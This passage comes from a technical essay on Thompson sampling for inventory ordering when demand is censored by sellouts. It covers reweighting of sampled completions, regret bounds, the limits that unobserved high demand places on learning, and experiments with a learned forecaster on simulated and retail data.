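The error is in the first draw, which accounts for the sellout in round 1 but not the one in round 2. The second sellout is further evidence for the high type. Given the whole history, the first demand is 2 with probability 0.483, not 0.571. If the sampler uses 0.483 and then truncates the second draw as before, it draws two 2s with probability 0.276, and the high type again has probability 0.862.

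Fong and Lehmann (2022), in *A Predictive Approach to Bayesian Nonparametric Survival Analysis*, met the same problem with patients who leave a study before the event of interest. They call one-at-a-time truncation "intuitive, but incorrect", and they repair it with weights. Each time the sampler reaches a censored outcome, it notes the probability that its current forecast gave to exceeding the limit. The weight of a completion is the product of these survival probabilities. In the example, the forecast gives a sellout probability 0.7 in round 1. In round 2 it gives 0.7 after a 2, and 1 after a 3:

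| Drawn demands | One-at-a-time probability | Weight | Probability after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 2 | 0.327 | 0.49 | 0.276 |
| 2, then 3 | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.207 |
| 3, then 2 | 0.171 | 0.70 | 0.207 |
| 3, then 3 | 0.257 | 0.70 | 0.310 |

The reweighted probabilities are exact, and the high type has probability 0.862. They are also symmetric in the two rounds, as they should be, whereas one-at-a-time truncation makes a 2 followed by a 3 more likely than a 3 followed by a 2.

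With more sellouts, the error shrinks in absolute terms but grows in relative terms. After five sellouts at an order of 1, the low type has a posterior probability of 0.010, but one-at-a-time truncation gives 0.030, so a shop using it would place the order suited to the low type three times as often as it should.

To get a single completion, the sampler can draw many candidates and pick one with probability proportional to its weight, which is nearly exact if there are enough candidates. It can also draw one candidate at a time, accept it with probability equal to its weight, and otherwise start again. This is exact, but the acceptance rate equals the model's probability of the sellouts, which is 0.58 in the example and can be tiny after a long history. Fong and Lehmann resample their candidates whenever the weights become too uneven, and find that processing the data in random order keeps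 the weights more even. On 50 simulated survival times, about 76% of them censored, their draws closely matched the exact posterior.

The algorithm of Mukherjee and colleagues truncates without reweighting. This is exact if each conditional distribution depends on the values generated so far and on the whole history, as they write it. But they train the network to forecast the next demand only from the rounds before it. If the sampler uses such a forecast for a past round and ignores later sellouts, it makes the error above. If it feeds in the whole history and asks for a new demand, the forecast already reflects that past round's sellout, and truncation counts it a second time. In the example, this second procedure gives the high type a probability of 0.895. So even a perfectly trained forecaster can produce wrong completions.

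### Regret with exact completions

The regret bound for K arms is useless when the arms form a continuum, because K is infinite. Convexity replaces the assumption of finitely many arms. The average cost of an order is a convex function of its size, and as Bubeck and colleagues explain, changing a convex function at one point forces it to change at many neighbouring points. Each order therefore gives the shop information about other order sizes.

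Bakhtiari, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Bandit Convex Optimisation*, prove that the total Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when the action is a single number and the loss is convex, bounded and not too steep. Their decision-maker sees a noisy value of the loss at the chosen action. The shop does not, so Mukherjee and colleagues replace the cost with something it can see. They rewrite the cost as

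ℓ(x, d) = (h + b)(x − d)⁺ − bx + bd.

The last term does not depend on the order, so dropping it leaves the regret unchanged. The remaining terms depend only on the order and the unsold stock, (x − d)⁺.

They estimate the unsold stock by a randomisation. The shop draws a number U uniformly between 0 and *x* and records 1 if demand was at most U and 0 otherwise. The chance of recording 1 is (x − d)⁺/x, so the record times *x* equals the unsold stock on average. The shop can always fill in the record, because a sellout means that demand was above *x* and hence above U. The randomisation is unnecessary, since the unsold stock is *x* − S. If the shop orders 5 and demand is 8, it can compute −5*b*, which is its true cost of 3*b* minus 8*b*, a term that does not depend on the order.

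The full sales record contains more information than this one number. The argument still holds, because Russo and Van Roy's method bounds the information ratio under any posterior, and additional information can only lower the ratio. With exact completions, the shop's total regret is therefore of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

The result depends on ordering a single product. Bakhtiari and colleagues show that Thompson sampling can fail catastrophically for general convex losses in many dimensions. When the loss is an unknown convex, monotone function of one weighted sum of the action's *d* coordinates, they prove a regret bound of order *d*^2.5 √T. *Thompson Sampling for Non-Monotone Convex Ridge Bandits* (2026) argues that monotonicity is not needed for polynomial regret. A shop whose products compete for shelf space or the same customers may have a loss outside these classes.

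### The price of a learned model

Mukherjee and colleagues then bound the extra regret from a learned model:

regret with learned completions ≤ regret with exact completions + C √(T (2 + log V) W / 2).

Here C = M × max(h, b) bounds how much regret can vary within a round. W is the total mismatch, which is the sum over rounds of the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the sampled completions from the true distribution. The expectation is over the histories that the shop meets while using the model.

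The proof compares two shops, one with exact completions and one with learned ones. Customers behave the same way in both, so their histories can differ in distribution only because the shops' orders do, and the divergence between the histories is the sum of the divergences between the order distributions. Each order is a function of a completion, so the divergence between orders is at most the divergence between completions.

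This argument yields divergences with the model's distribution first, whereas training controls those with the true distribution first. The overlap constant V converts a bound on the second kind into a bound on the first, provided the model never gives an event more than V times its true probability. No finite V exists if the model gives positive probability to something impossible, as the urn does for the coin with the same unknown face on both sides.

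Another assumption, that the ideal shop's expected regret in a given round does not depend on its history, is harder to accept. In the example with two types, a shop that has seen a demand of 3 knows the type and has no further regret, while a shop that has seen only two sellouts has an expected regret of 0.285 in the next round if *h* = *b* = 1. The assumption fails there and wherever else some histories are more informative than others. Without it, Pinsker's inequality still gives a bound, but with T in place of √T.

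Even with the assumption, the penalty can grow faster than √T, because W is a sum over rounds. If every round adds the same mismatch, W grows in proportion to T, and so does the whole penalty. The loss per round then stays constant, like the penalty for uncensored outcomes.

Nobody can measure W directly, because the sales record hides the demands above each order. Mukherjee and colleagues bound it by the model's excess censored log-loss on the histories the shop meets:

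W ≤ ((1 + c log T)/η) × excess censored log-loss.

This needs two more conditions. After every history, the shop must order the maximum M with probability at least η, because only that order is certain to reveal the demand. When the model generates a completion, its error at the *s*th value must be at most *c*/*s* times its error at the first.

The first condition is expensive to meet. Suppose that demand is uniform between 0 and 10 and that *h* = *b* = 1. The best order is 5, which costs 2.5 per round on average, while ordering 10 costs 5. With η = 0.05, the maximum orders alone add an average of 0.125 per round, or 75 over 600 rounds. For a fixed η, total regret therefore grows in proportion to T unless the maximum is the best order. Shrinking η in proportion to 1/√T limits this added cost to a constant multiple of √T, but it multiplies the penalty by T^(1/4), which is 10 for 10,000 rounds.

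The second condition excludes models that predict the next outcome correctly but are wrong about how outcomes depend on one another, such as the earlier model that always forecasts 1/2 for an arm with a uniform prior. Cai and colleagues' bound for uncensored outcomes does not need this condition because its log-loss covers the whole row.

### When the shop has never ordered enough

Coverage matters beyond the proof because, without it, sales records cannot distinguish some demand distributions. Suppose two distributions agree up to the largest order the shop has ever placed and differ above it. Both assign the same probability to every possible sales record, so their posterior odds stay equal to their prior odds however many rounds pass without a larger order. The censored log-loss cannot distinguish them in training either.

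Hssaine and Sinclair (2024), in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, calculate exactly how much this costs a shop that has to choose one order from old sales records. Let λ be the largest past order and G the probability that demand falls below λ. They assume nothing about the distribution of demand except that the best order is at most M. If G is at least γ, the γ-quantile lies within the range the shop has seen, and with enough data the shop can find it. If G is smaller, then even with infinitely many records no rule can guarantee a loss per round below

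h (b − (b + h)G)(M − λ) / ((b + h)(1 − G)).

Suppose that *h* = 1, *b* = 9 and M = 10, and that the shop has never ordered more than 5 and has sold out half the time. The target γ is 0.9 but G is 0.5. The formula gives a loss of 4 per round, and ordering 9 guarantees that the shop loses no more than that. If all the hidden demand is at 5, the best order is 5, and ordering 9 wastes 4 units. If it is all at 10, the best order is 10. Ordering 9 then leaves the shop one unit short in half the rounds, which costs 4.5, but saves 0.5 by leaving one unit fewer unsold in the others. The loss is 4 in both cases, and any other order loses more in one of them, so the shop cannot guarantee a smaller loss.

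Hssaine and Sinclair turn this into a practical rule. They estimate G from the records at the largest order, since records at smaller orders would bias the estimate. If G is clearly above γ, the order is the estimated quantile. If G is clearly below γ, the order is the hedge, which is 9 in the example. If the data are inconclusive, the order is λ.

A parametric model avoids this problem by assuming a shape for the whole demand distribution. Once a shop has fitted a Weibull distribution to demands below 5, the fit also gives probabilities for demands above 5, so the shop can learn the best order without ever placing it. If demand does not follow a Weibull distribution, the shop will be confident in wrong probabilities for the demands it has not seen.

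A shop that orders repeatedly can also learn about higher demand by ordering more. Thompson sampling does this whenever a completion contains enough high demands to push the quantile above the old orders, and each larger order then reveals a new part of the distribution. But a completion contains high demands only if the model gives them some probability. If the model was trained on records with low orders, the data do not determine its upper tail, which depends instead on its architecture and starting point. If that tail is too thin, the shop rarely places the larger orders that would correct it.

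### The experiments

Mukherjee and colleagues built their sampler from Chronos-2, a pretrained time-series forecasting model, and a small network that turns its output into a distribution with an invertible F. The network also takes as input a Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard estimate of a distribution from censored data.

The version they tested departs from probability matching by drawing several completions in each round, computing the oracle action for each and ordering the median. Like the majority vote over several draws, this reduces exploration. In the example with two types, the median of three exact draws is an order of 3 with probability 0.948 instead of 0.862. The median makes the orders less sensitive to an occasional extreme completion, but the regret bound does not cover it unless the difference counts as part of the mismatch. The sampler also starts with three warm-up rounds,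 for instance at the maximum order, which help reveal the upper part of the demand distribution.

The first test used Weibull demand over 600 rounds, with *h* = 1 and γ equal to 0.5, 0.9 or 0.98. At these values, the best order sells out in 50%, 10% and 2% of rounds, respectively. The sampler matched or slightly outperformed Thompson sampling with the correct Weibull model at all three levels. A rule that fitted the model only to the uncensored demands did much worse at γ = 0.5, where sellouts are most common.

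Two further tests, of 60 rounds each, gave the methods misleading preparation:

- **Wrong family.** The researchers trained the network on four other families of distributions and tested it on Weibull demand. It had much lower regret than Thompson sampling with a model suited to the training families. At γ = 0.9 and 0.98 it stayed close to Thompson sampling with the correct model, but at γ = 0.5 it lost more in the early rounds.
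- **Wrong parameters.** They then tested it on Weibull demand with parameters outside the training range. Thompson sampling with a prior fitted to the training range did badly, while the network adapted.

They also varied the amount of training data and the size of the network. Models with a lower censored log-loss on new records tended to have lower regret, most clearly when the difference came from the amount of data. Larger networks did not reliably do better.

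The last test used retail sales from the SuperStore dataset, with λ controlling how heavily the records were censored. The network had trained on other real datasets. The newsvendor costs were:

| Product category | λ | Learned completions | Kaplan–Meier | Hssaine and Sinclair's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 19.9 |
| Technology | 3 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Technology | 15 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
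| Furniture | 1 | 4.1 | 16.0 | 19.8 |
| Furniture | 3 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 17.4 |
| Furniture | 15 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Office supplies | 1 | 48.2 | 52.6 | 15.9 |
| Office supplies | 3 | 12.7 | 36.9 | 15.7 |
| Office supplies | 15 | 12.8 | 10.0 | 10.4 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that learned completions help most under heavy censoring. The results for technology and furniture support this, but for office supplies at λ = 1 the learned completions cost three times as much as Hssaine and Sinclair's rule, which assumes the worst about unobserved demand. With that much censoring, the records contain almost no information about the upper part of the demand distribution, so the completions depend on what the network learned from other products, which was a good guide for furniture but a poor one for office supplies.
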